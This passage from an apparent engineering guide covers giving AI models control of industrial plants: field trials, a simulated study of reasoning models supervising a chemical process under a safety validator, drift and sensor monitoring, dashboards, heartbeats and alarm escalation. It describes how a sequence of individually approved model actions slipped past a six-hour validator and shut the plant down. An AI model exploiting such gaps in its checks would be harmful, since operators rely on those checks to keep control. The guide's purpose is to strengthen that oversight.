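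When Google gave the model control, it also set tighter limits on what the model could do. It kept the model within a narrower operating range than it might have, accepting smaller savings. The system discarded low-confidence actions, and both the system and the local controller checked the rest against safety limits. Operators could exit AI control at any time, and local rules then took over. Google reported that savings, measured against past performance, still grew from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months.

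A comparison with the past can confuse the model's effect with changes in weather or equipment. Luo and colleagues, who worked at Google, DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane, used a better design in two commercial facilities. For three months, the model and the conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days. They discarded the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The model used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand. These are company figures too, but other plants could copy the method if their process recovers quickly from a handover.

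The trial also showed how many limits a plant has to write down before a model can act alone. The model had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measured conditions. Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation broke a limit, but struggled to list all the limits in advance. In advisory mode, an operator can reject a recommendation that breaks an unlisted limit.

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, went further and let a model directly move two valves that control a distillation column, which purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the supplier's account, describes three steps. The model was first trained in a simulator. Operators then entered its recommended valve positions by hand while engineers refined it. The model controlled the column itself only after that.

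The first closed-loop test lasted 35 days in early 2022. After a further field test of almost a year, ENEOS formally adopted the system, according to Yokogawa (2023). Yokogawa reports that the model used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, which was the baseline because conventional controllers had never managed this task. If the model stops, somebody probably has to work the valves by hand again, and how well that goes depends on how much the crew has practised.

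During the 35 days, operators telephoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later grew comfortable with it, but the calls suggest that they either did not know whether they had the authority to stop it or felt unsure about using that authority. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) warns that unfamiliar operating patterns can reduce operators' acceptance even when a controller performs well. Liveline's trust term penalised this kind of unfamiliar operation.

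At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several models from the same supplier jointly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) says that engineers trained the models in a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. The company's initial results show 10 to 15 per cent less use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases), about 5 per cent less use of power, and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way. The published figures for both plants omit how often operators stopped the models and how often the models approached a safety limit. Another plant would want to know both before adopting a similar system.

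### Deciding in advance what counts as safe enough

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal test for a model that is about to take control. The plant first writes a contract that specifies the conditions the model must handle, the highest acceptable probability of failure, the tolerated risk of approving an unsafe model, and the fallback controller. A second model then estimates the probability of failure from simulated stress tests. The method adds a safety margin based on how much such estimates understated the probability of failure for earlier models.

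Suppose the contract allows a 5 per cent probability of failure. If the estimate is 2 per cent and the margin is 2 percentage points, the total is 4 per cent and the plant can use the model. If the margin is 4 points, the total is 6 per cent, so the test is inconclusive and the fallback stays in control. If the estimate is 7 per cent, the plant rejects the model whatever the margin.

In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of the models that this test approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. The test gave a definite answer for 88.6 per cent of models. Because it still approved some unsafe models and its guarantee covers only the conditions in the contract, a plant would also need shadow mode and a limited live trial. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for data-centre cooling, proposes starting live control on a non-critical part of the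 system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises full deployment only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the return to the old controller.

### Reasoning models in charge of a simulated plant

Alhazmi's study tested closed-loop authority in detail on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant whose reactor is unstable without control. The reasoning models chose from a limited set of actions, which included the setpoint changes, control loops and procedures described earlier. They could also order an orderly shutdown or take no action.

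A validator program screened each proposal. It first checked the size of the change, the allowed range and the time since the last change. For setpoint changes and loop activations, it then simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected any action that would cause an automatic shutdown, make one happen sooner, or leave too little margin on temperature or pressure. After a rejection, the model could make one more proposal, and if that was also rejected, the system took no action.

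Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise, which gave 39 matched 48-hour episodes for every configuration. In 15 episodes, the right decision was to do nothing. In another 15, the basic controllers alone would let the reactor pressure reach its shutdown limit, and in the other 9, the plant had to change its product grade. The baselines were the basic controllers, the full set of conventional control loops, and a script that applied nine simple rules to the same information and actions.

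| Supervisor | Automatic shutdowns in 39 episodes | Unnecessary interventions in 15 episodes | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controllers only | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Scripted rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

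Shutdown counts alone overstate how well the reasoning models performed. They had only three shutdowns in 156 episodes, but full conventional control had none, never intervened unnecessarily, and produced 6 to 14 per cent more. The reasoning models were better than the script at identifying causes. Sonnet 5 at high effort got its first diagnosis right in only 10 of 39 episodes but ended with the right one in 26, against 3 for the script.

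The validator contributed little to the best results. When Alhazmi removed it, Sonnet 5 at high effort still completed all 39 episodes. The bounded set of actions probably contributed more, because it included conventional loops that could rescue the plant in the tested cases.

Changes that each pass a check can still cause a failure together, as happened in one shutdown. The feed composition was varying at random, and the plant would have recovered by itself. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault and made five changes between hours 4.0 and 9.6, including a 25 per cent production cut and new reactor and pressure setpoints. Together, these changes caused large swings in the downstream vessels, and the stripper, which removes light components from the product, drained until the plant shut down at hour 16.5. The validator's checks covered only the next six hours, so even the check on the last change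 ended at hour 15.6.

In a simpler example, a tank is 50 per cent full and the plant shuts down when it is empty. At hours 0, 2, 4 and 6, the model makes a change that drains the tank by one more percentage point an hour. When it proposes the fourth change, the level is 38 per cent and will fall by 4 points an hour. A six-hour simulation therefore ends at 14 per cent, and the validator passes the change. The tank runs empty nine and a half hours after that change. To catch this, the validator would have to look further ahead, assess the whole sequence of changes, or require a minimum level. Alhazmi's validator had no minimum level for the vessels.

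In the simulation, the models and the validator also had exact information about the plant's state and the disturbances to come, which no real plant could provide. Poor forecasts therefore can't explain the unnecessary interventions. Alhazmi proposes a gate that blocks any action while the plant is on course for a safe result without intervention. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios, a conservative gate cut autonomous coverage, the share of running time without a handover to an operator, from 1.00 to 0.408. Over 48 hours, that would leave operators in charge for about 28, so a plant with a gate this conservative can't also plan on a smaller crew.

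The models' performance also depended on the information they were given. In the first design, the summary of the plant's state showed how close each measurement was to its safety limit, but listed product targets only as plain numbers beside the measurements. In one scenario, Sonnet 5 took no action when the product was 13.6 percentage points away from its target grade. Alhazmi then added the gap between target and actual value to the summary. Across the nine grade-change episodes, the average error fell from 4.8 to 0.3 points with the same model and instructions. Anyone who changes the summary therefore changes the controller, and should repeat the tests that justified its level of authority.

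### Giving authority for some tasks and not others

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) offers evidence for setting authority task by task. In its simulation, a language model chose new purity targets for a distillation column every five minutes. The model's error was about a third of a conventional model predictive controller's when the column had to move to its target from unusual conditions, but about ten times the controller's when the column was already on target and the feed changed. A plant that got similar results might let the language model plan changes of conditions and leave routine control to the conventional system.

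Rosenthal also found a failure that built up over several decisions. In 6 of 10 runs at one operating point, the language model began proposing the column's current, off-target purity as the new target. A safety check simulated 30 minutes ahead and let the early proposals through because each looked harmless. It blocked later ones but replaced them with the last accepted target, which had already drifted. One extra line in the model's instructions prevented the problem in all 10 runs.

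The check itself caused problems because the target purity was exactly at a safety limit. This overlap accounted for 534 of the check's 590 interventions, and at one operating point the check stopped all 50 runs at the first step. Before giving a model control, engineers need to leave some room between its targets and the limits that will stop it.

### Moving up and stepping back

Giving the model more authority requires evidence that fits the new level. Accurate forecasts can justify letting it advise operators, but they provide little evidence about the effects of its own actions.

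| Step up | Evidence to demand | Grounds for stepping back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow to advisory mode | Enough real upsets to estimate sensitivity; an acceptable share of true alerts; time to check and respond | A long run of false alerts, missed upsets, a faulty sensor or a change to the plant |
| Advisory mode to approval of each action | Records showing which recommendations operators accepted, and whether they were right | Operators accept changes without checking them |
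| Approval of each action to closed-loop mode | Tests of the model's effect on the plant; written limits; a fallback that the crew has practised; a fair comparison with the existing controller | A broken limit, a response that differs from the prediction, or a fallback that is out of service |

Plants can set numerical thresholds for some of these grounds. If 7.9 per cent of the steam model's alerts are true and alerts are independent, the chance that 37 in a row are all false is about 5 per cent. At eleven alerts a week, a run of 37 takes a little over three weeks. Such a run is a reasonable trigger for returning the model to shadow mode and investigating, though it does not prove that the model has deteriorated.

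A clean record also needs careful interpretation. *BALLAST* requires 5,000 changes without a violation before full operation, and any violation returns the system to a fixed configuration. Even after 5,000 clean changes, the true violation rate could be as high as 0.06 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At the fastest permitted pace of 720 changes a day, that rate would mean a violation every two or three days. Where a single violation could injure somebody, no trial of practical length can justify closed-loop mode by itself, and safety has to come from limits and equipment that do not depend on the model.

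Reducing the model's authority should require much less evidence than increasing it. Ashcraft says that an operator who sees something inexplicable is "obligated to turn it off". The operator must therefore be able to do so without calling a manager, even at night, and must understand the controller well enough to notice that something is wrong. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer whom Chemical Processing also interviewed, watched two operators deal with equipment failures under conventional advanced control. One saw that a cooling fan's belt had broken, realized that the controller would respond by cutting the feed, and adjusted it to hold the feed steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator, asked about a feed cut on the same type of unit, could say only that the controller had done it.

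## Building the monitoring dashboard

Operators can reject a forecast or switch a model off only if they can see what it predicts and whether it is still working. The model owner needs different information, mostly about slow changes that nobody would notice in a single shift. Putting all of it on one screen makes it harder for both to find what they need.

### What the operator and the model owner each need

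For the reactor alert at 02:10, the information divides like this:

| Information | Example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 70 per cent chance of reaching 160 °C within 40 minutes | Operator |
| Time left | 25 minutes at the earliest | Operator |
| Evidence | Cooling-water flow down by a third; temperature still flat | Operator |
| Suggested response | Cut the feed from 20 to 18 tonnes an hour | Operator |
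| Model state | Valid; last calculated one minute ago | Both |
| Input health | Two of 40 sensors missing since midnight | Model owner |
| Drift | How far each input has moved from the training data | Model owner |
| Error | Forecast minus actual temperature, shift by shift | Model owner |
| Version | Which model is running and what data it learned from | Model owner |

The first five rows belong on the screen that operators already watch, beside the temperature trend and the alarms. CISA recommends building model displays into existing operator screens where possible. Operators would soon stop looking at a separate screen for the steam-header model, because it would show no alert at 99 of every 100 checks.

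Even a message that reaches the control room can go unnoticed if understanding it takes an extra step. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 North American blackout, describes a case at MISO, which coordinated the grid in the region. MISO received alarms that circuit breakers had opened in Ohio. Its operators couldn't click on an alarm for details, so they had to look up which power line the breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

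### Missing and frozen sensors

The model owner's checks should start with the sensors, because a forecast based on a dead instrument can look perfectly normal. Software can check four things about each reading:

1. A new value has arrived on time.
2. The value is physically possible and has not changed faster than the process can.
3. The value still varies as much as it usually does.
4. The value agrees with related instruments.

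The third check finds frozen sensors. If the cooling-water meter normally fluctuates in the second decimal place and has never repeated a reading more than four times in a row, twenty identical readings in a row are a good reason to distrust it. The fourth check would have found the faulty meter in the night alert, because its readings were inconsistent with the outlet thermometer's.

These checks have to run on the raw data because many systems fill a gap with the last good value, which hides the gap and gives the model a plausible number. The checks can also mistake a healthy, steady signal for a frozen one, because some historians store a value only when it changes.

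### Control charts on forecast errors

A control chart plots a quantity over time against two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below its normal average. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate. CISA suggests this method, called statistical process control, for spotting odd values in a model's output. The chart is more informative when it plots forecast errors, which can be calculated once the true values are known.

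Suppose the reactor model also forecasts the temperature 40 minutes ahead. In testing, its errors averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, so the limits are ±1.5 °C. If the owner plots one error an hour and the errors follow a normal distribution, one will fall outside the limits about every 370 hours, or 15 days, even when the model is working properly.

If a fouled heat exchanger makes every forecast half a degree too low, each hourly error has a 2.3 per cent chance of crossing a limit, so the chart takes 44 hours on average to show the problem. Plotting the average error for each eight-hour shift cuts the standard deviation to 0.18 °C and the limits to ±0.53 °C. The shift chart shows the same fault after about 18 hours on average and reduces false signals to one every four months. A sudden error of several degrees would appear sooner on the hourly chart, so it makes sense to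 keep both.

The steam model predicts events, so its owner can count alerts instead, without knowing which were true. At an average of eleven a week, the standard deviation is about 3.3 if alerts are independent, so more than 21 in a week would be unusual.

### Comparing current data with the training data

Drift is a change in the plant or its data that makes a model less reliable than it was when tested. One way to look for it is to compare recent sensor readings with the training data. For example, low, medium and high reactor feed rates might make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the feed-rate readings in the training data, but 30, 30 and 40 per cent of this month's.

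The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test adds up the shares from the lowest range to the highest and finds the largest gap between the two running totals. The totals are 50, 80 and 100 per cent in training and 30, 60 and 100 per cent now, so the largest gap is 20 percentage points. The test then calculates how likely a gap of that size would be if nothing had changed. (Software usually applies it to the individual readings, without grouping them.)

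With enough data, the test detects differences that don't matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), a paper on credit scoring, gives the example of a 50/50 split that becomes 50.5/49.5. With 100,000 customers, chance would produce a gap this large only 0.15 per cent of the time, so the test reports a change that most practitioners would ignore. A sensor read every second produces 86,400 readings a day. Each reading is also close to the last, so the readings aren't independent and the test overstates the evidence for a change.

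The population stability index measures the size of the change instead. For each range, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the shares, and then adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (current share − training share) × ln(current share ÷ training share)

| Feed rate | Training share | Current share | Change | ln(ratio) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
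| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.24** |

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The reactor's value of 0.24 therefore counts as a small change, even though a fifth of the readings have moved from the low range to the high range. Some monitoring software uses a threshold of 0.2, which would flag this data.

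These thresholds don't depend on the number of readings or ranges. If nothing has changed and the training set is large, the index still averages roughly the number of ranges minus one, divided by the number of current readings, by chance. With ten ranges and 50 readings, that is 0.18.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches from an unchanging set of census data on incomes and counted how often each method reported drift over 30 days. With ten ranges and a threshold of 0.2, the index gave a false signal on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on none with batches of 300. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged fewer than 0.5 false signals over the 30 days at every batch size. This is suspiciously low, because a test set to a 5 per cent error rate should average 1.5 false signals in 30 days even on a single input, and the paper does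 not explain the difference.

The index also breaks down when the plant enters a range absent from the training data, because the formula then divides by zero. Software often replaces the zero with a tiny share, and the size of that share affects the index. If 5 per cent of current readings fall in the new range, they add 0.31 to the index when the substitute is 0.01 per cent, but only 0.19 when it is 0.1 per cent. It is safer to report readings outside the training range separately.

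With many sensors, false signals add up. Testing 40 inputs daily at the 5 per cent level would give about two false signals a day. Dividing the threshold by 40, known as the Bonferroni correction, reduces that to about one every 20 days but makes small changes harder to detect.

Liveline's system uses both methods in a weekly check. Gu and colleagues report an average of 3.2 retraining cycles per product each quarter. Worse performance triggered 32 per cent of them, and equipment or process changes triggered the other 68 per cent. A maintenance record of a heater replacement may therefore be at least as useful to the model owner as a statistical test. Retraining doesn't always work, since 22 per cent of the retrained models failed their tests.

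### Why drift and error can disagree

Inputs can change without making forecasts worse. If the model's training data included three summers, warmer cooling water in June may raise the index while the forecasts stay accurate. It is more dangerous when forecasts get worse while the inputs look normal. When a heat exchanger fouls, for example, the feed rate and water flow may stay in their usual ranges, but the same flow removes less heat. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) calls the first kind of change feature drift and the second concept drift. Comparing each input with its training data can reveal only feature drift.

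The index doesn't show the cause of a change either. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that it gives the same result whether the population has changed or only the way of measuring it. In a plant, a recalibrated flow meter could look just like a real change in flow. They also warn against watching only the average prediction, because shifts in two inputs can cancel out.

Measuring forecast error avoids these problems, but the true outcome has to be known first. That takes 40 minutes for the reactor temperature and can take weeks for the Port Arthur model that forecasts when to clean heater tubes. The steam model is harder to check because only about one upset occurs each week. Three or more misses in five upsets would be strong evidence of a fault, since a model with the normal sensitivity of 90 per cent would miss that many less than 1 per cent of the time. But five upsets take about five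 weeks, and a model whose sensitivity had fallen to 50 per cent would have only a 50 per cent chance of missing three or more.

If operators acted on a forecast, the owner should judge that case separately. The owner should also keep errors during start-up separate from errors in steady running.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that helps separate harmful changes from harmless ones without waiting for outcomes. The method produces many slightly different versions of a model's final layer. On data from normal conditions, it records how often the version that disagrees most with the main model differs from its predictions. In use, it raises a flag when disagreement on new data is higher than almost all of those recorded values. However, the tests used medical records and images, and all the versions learned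 from the same past data. If the heat exchanger fouls and the inputs look normal, the versions may all agree on the wrong answer.

### Showing uncertainty

Operators need to know how uncertain a forecast is in terms they can act on. "Upset in 35 minutes" suggests more precision than the model has. If the likely range is 25 to 45 minutes, the most useful figure is 25, because an operator who needs 12 minutes to check and 5 to respond has to finish by then. The dashboard can show the full range on the trend as a band that widens into the future.

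The screen could show the model's track record beside any percentage, for example "7 of the last 10 alerts at this level were true". When the plant is operating outside the conditions the model was trained on, the percentages can't be trusted, so the screen should not show them.

### Showing reasons

An explanation can help the operator decide what to check, as it did in the night alert, but it can't confirm the forecast because it comes from the same model.

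The best controlled evidence from factory workers concerns visual inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, in which 48 workers each judged 200 images of circuit boards, with about ten seconds per image. Some saw only a quality score from the AI, while others also saw a heatmap marking the suspicious area. The heatmap raised task performance by 7.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0).

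This substantial gain may not carry over to a control room. A worker can look at the marked spot and see whether a component is missing, but an operator can't check a predicted pressure drop this way because it hasn't happened yet. The AI was also very accurate, finding 92.9 per cent of the defects by itself, so workers would have scored higher even if the explanations had only made them follow it more often. Most of the steam model's alerts are false, so explanations with the same effect could do harm there.

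*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) comes closer to plant operation. Three experienced press-line operators from a car factory used a simulated control panel based on a month of data from a hydraulic press. Each operator handled four faults with each of two interfaces. One interface showed only warnings and error codes, and the other added causes, confidence indicators and recommended actions. Apak measured response time, accuracy, workload (with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire) and trust (with a 12-item scale).

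Operators reportedly worked harder to interpret warnings with the plain interface, and their trust varied more. With the explanations, their trust was more balanced and they understood the situation better. But the paper gives no scores for any of the four measures, so the size of the effect on trust or workload is unknown. Operators may also have remembered some answers, because the same faults appeared under both interfaces. The second interface added three things at once, so the study can't show which of them helped. The study is a reasonable basis for a larger trial, but not for choosing a design.

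CISA considers it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial control. Until better evidence exists, a plant can test its own screens by showing operators recorded true and false alerts, with and without explanations, and measuring how often they accept the true ones and reject the false ones. Small changes may matter, as adding one quantity did in Alhazmi's simulated plant.

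### The alarm failure before the 2003 blackout

A good display can still fail without anyone noticing. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stalled shortly after 14:14. No more alarms sounded, appeared on screen or came off the printer. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct measurements, and operators could have checked the screens by hand, but they didn't know they needed to.

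At 14:41 the main server running the alarm software failed. Its work, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. Paper kept scrolling through the control room's strip charts, but the pens drew straight lines at the last valid values. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed.

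The computer support staff received automatic messages about the servers but did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm software was still frozen. The staff did not check with operators that alarms were arriving. They first heard that alarms were missing at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm. By then, three major power lines had failed after touching trees.

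Meanwhile, the operators had treated the lack of alarms as evidence that all was well. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the information. The alarm failure was only one cause of the blackout, alongside overgrown trees and a poor understanding of how close the grid was to its limits. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and places responsibility on people's decisions and failures to act. One such failure was not setting up FirstEnergy's alarm system to warn operators when it stopped working.

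### A heartbeat and a "model not valid" state

A predictive model that has stopped could go unnoticed for much longer, because a working model usually raises no alert. The steam model raises one every 15 hours on average. If it stopped, operators would have to wait 46 hours before the silence had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring in a working model. A more specific model would raise fewer false alerts, so its failure could go unnoticed for longer. At 99.9 per cent specificity, the same wait would be 11 days.

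The remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the model's software sends at fixed intervals even when there is nothing to report. A program on a different computer checks for it. The steam model runs every ten minutes, so two missed heartbeats would reveal a failure within about 20 minutes.

The heartbeat should include the time of the newest measurement and the time of the latest calculation, because one that shows only that the program is running would have passed FirstEnergy's restart check. Once a shift, the software can run a recorded upset, marked as a test, through the whole chain and confirm that an alert reaches the operator's screen. The screen itself should calculate the age of the forecast, because a frozen display could otherwise keep showing "valid", like the pens on the strip charts.

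When a check fails, the dashboard should remove the forecast and show that the model is not valid, since when, and why. For example: "Reactor model not valid since 02:22. Flow meter and outlet thermometer disagree. 160 °C alarm working." An empty space or an old number could pass for good news. Some findings justify this change and others don't:

| Finding | Operator's screen | Model owner |
|---|---|---|
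| Heartbeat late or test alert missing | Not valid | Repairs it |
| Important sensor missing, frozen or contradicted | Not valid | Arranges a check of the sensor |
| Plant outside the conditions the model learned from | Not valid | Reviews if it happens often |
| Average forecast error outside its limits for a shift | Not valid | Investigates before restoring it |
| High stability index on one input, errors normal | No change | Investigates |

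The rules for marking the model invalid shouldn't be too strict. If the reactor model has 40 inputs, each faulty 0.5 per cent of the time, and any fault makes the model invalid, operators will be without it 18 per cent of the time. The owner should find out beforehand which sensors the model can do without. Whether the dashboard should also make a sound when the model becomes invalid depends on the plant's alarm priorities.

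### Fermilab's specification

*AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed plan for this kind of monitoring at Fermilab, a US particle-physics laboratory. The laboratory's accelerators share one control system with more than 500,000 devices, setpoints and readings, and the paper describes what that system needs before it can use predictive models routinely. It is a specification, so it gives no results.

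Each model would come with its own monitoring scripts, which check that the distributions of its inputs and predictions still match those in the data used to build and test it. A standard tool inside the control system would show operators and specialists the results and details of the installed model. They could also use it to pause and resume the model, change its level of autonomy where the model allows it, and start automatic retraining. The control system would log these commands. Every model would also need a primary and a secondary owner on call to deal with problems.

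A separate application would track models from the first idea to installation. The staff who manage the control system would use it, for example, to prevent two models that affect each other from going into service at the same time. An operator watching only one of the models probably could not foresee that conflict.

A chemical plant could adopt most of this design, but it would need to add a heartbeat and a "not valid" state, which are not among the monitoring tool's listed functions. Because operators and specialists share the tool, the plant would also have to decide which measures belong on the operator's normal screen.

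A plant should make its time stamps consistent before it displays the age of any forecast. According to Fermilab's plan, the laboratory uses at least five methods of time-stamping data, and some stamps may mark the start of a measurement while others mark its end. Miceli and colleagues recommend a single master clock.

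## Writing the escalation protocol

The escalation protocol specifies in advance who should respond to a dashboard alert, since this may not be obvious on a night shift. Most of what plants have learned over decades of managing alarms also applies to these alerts.

### How plants manage alarms

The International Society of Automation (ISA) published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009. An international version, IEC 62682, followed in 2014, and ISA based the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 on it. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, dates from 1999. Its fourth edition came out in December 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

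Under both standards, an alarm tells the operator about a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that needs a timely response, so a message that needs no response is not an alarm. Staff from operations, process control, maintenance and safety apply this test in a review called rationalisation, where they examine alarms one at a time. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* lists some of their questions, such as whether the condition is abnormal and whether the operator has to act. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, adds that every alarm should have a defined response and come early enough for operators to carry it out.

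An alarm's priority depends on the consequence of not responding and the time available. An alarm that gives ten minutes to prevent a $100,000 loss should rank above one that gives two hours to prevent the same loss. If most alarms have high priority, the ranking no longer helps anyone choose between them.

The number of alarms matters too. These benchmarks come from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on all three documents:

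| Measure, for each operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average new alarms in ten minutes, steady running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80, 15 and 5% | No figure |

The target is one alarm every ten minutes because an operator is assumed to need about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the measurement recover. An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. It is usually defined as starting when more than ten arrive in ten minutes and ending when fewer than five do. Before the Toledo fire, the refinery averaged about 51 alarms every ten minutes for twelve hours.

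The benchmarks are rules of thumb, based largely on the experience of companies that helped write the documents. Sources apply them differently. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering says an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term, and Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* sets a target of fewer than 288 a day, which is the same rate. The IChemE Safety Centre classes that rate as sub-optimal, and its own target is equivalent to 144 a day.

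### The load from forty models

The steam-header model raises about eleven alerts a week. Forty models like it would raise about 62 a day, of which about five would be true. If one operator received them all, they would amount to 43 per cent of the target of 144 alarms a day, which may seem manageable.

The operator still has to deal with the alarms as well as the model's alerts. If the console is already at its target alarm rate, the alerts would bring the total to about 206 messages a day, or 1.4 every ten minutes. At four minutes each, checking the alerts would take more than four hours a day, nearly all of it on false ones. Displaying every alert as high priority would also raise the share of high-priority messages from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent.

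A plant could instead limit alerts to, say, a tenth of the alarm target, which is 14 a day. Nine of these models would reach that limit. If every model's specificity rose from 99 to 99.9 per cent with no loss of sensitivity, all forty together would stay within the limit, at about 11 alerts a day.

Daily averages don't show the risk of a flood. Models share sensors and equipment, so one faulty meter or dip in steam pressure could set off a dozen alerts. If alerts were independent, eleven would almost never arrive within ten minutes. Fitzpatrick, Metzger and colleagues, in *Applying Alarm Management*, note that floods can persist even after good basic design because a single event can cause several alarms at once. The simplest remedy is to group alerts with a shared input into one message that lists the affected models.

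Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* warns that operators can perhaps handle ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple, such as one that means "start the spare pump". A forecast that needs checking is not simple, so a plant should probably set a lower rate limit for forecast alerts than for alarms.

### Whether a forecast should count as an alarm

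ISA-18.2 uses "alert" for a notice of an abnormal condition that requires assessment or action but does not meet the criteria for an alarm. *When is an Alarm Not an Alarm*, a blog post by the consultancy exida, gives examples of messages that fail those criteria, including ones where the action is not urgent or someone other than the operator should respond.

According to ISA's *Enhanced and Advanced Alarm Methods* (2012), notifications from predictive models are often alerts rather than alarms, either because they aren't immediately urgent or because the control system can't treat them as alarms. But the ISA catalogue lists "predictive alarming" among the methods the report may cover, so whether these notifications are alerts or alarms isn't completely settled.

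Urgency depends on how far ahead the model forecasts. A forecast that heater tubes will need cleaning in three weeks is not an alarm. A forecast that steam pressure will collapse in 12 minutes is as urgent as many alarms, and classifying it as an alarm would give it a priority, a written response and regular testing. But 12 in 13 of the steam model's alerts are false, so adding them to the alarm list could teach operators to doubt the whole list.

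A sensible compromise is to keep forecasts on a separate list, but give the urgent ones a priority and a defined response and count them in the operator's load. The ordinary low-pressure alarm should stay in service because the model misses one upset in ten.

The rules are stricter if a plant counts an operator's response as protection against a major accident. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* says that such alarms need additional documentation, training, maintenance and testing. The alarm and response must meet the standard for a safety instrumented system if the plant claims that they reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten. The steam model could not support that claim because, at 90 per cent sensitivity, even a perfect response to its alerts would reduce upsets only by a factor of ten. If operators responded correctly to nine in ten true alerts, 19 per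 cent of upsets would still get through, so the factor would be about five.

### A budget for twelve minutes

Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* divides the handling of an alarm into detection, diagnosis, planning and action, and relates these to the time available. A written response does most of the planning beforehand. Suppose the steam model gives 12 minutes' warning, the average at Port Arthur, and that the standby boiler is warm enough to start in three:

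| Step | Minutes needed | Complete at minute |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 2 | 2 |
| Verify it | 4 | 6 |
| Start the boiler | 3 | 9 |
| Spare time | 3 | 12 |

If the operator then needs a supervisor's approval, which takes five minutes, the boiler will not be running until minute 14. That is two minutes late, even though the forecast was right and everyone did their job correctly.

Smart Industry's *Future of manufacturing still depends on human judgment*, an article by a training company executive, suggests requiring approval for AI recommendations above a certain threshold. That may suit a change planned for next week. For urgent decisions, LNS Research's *Scaling AI Trust & Plant Credibility* recommends giving front-line staff authority to act without waiting for permission, while anything outside preset limits goes to a senior operator. Both are opinions, but the second fits the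 steam header's time budget better.

The plant could keep the approval if the supervisor considered the request while the operator checked the alert. The boiler would then be running at minute 10. It would be simpler to approve the standard response in advance and only inform the supervisor when it happens.

If warning times are spread evenly from 6 to 18 minutes around that average, a nine-minute response will be late for a quarter of warnings, and a 14-minute response will be late for two-thirds. When the dashboard shows less than nine minutes' warning, the operator should skip the check and start the boiler, because even an unchecked alert is worth acting on at these prices.

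### What the protocol has to specify

A protocol needs a trigger, a first responder, a deadline, the evidence to collect, the next person to contact, a default action and a condition for closing the case. Problems with the process and problems with the model need separate versions:

| Part | Steam pressure may collapse | The model may be faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Alert during steady running | Model not valid, several missed upsets, or 37 false alerts in a row |
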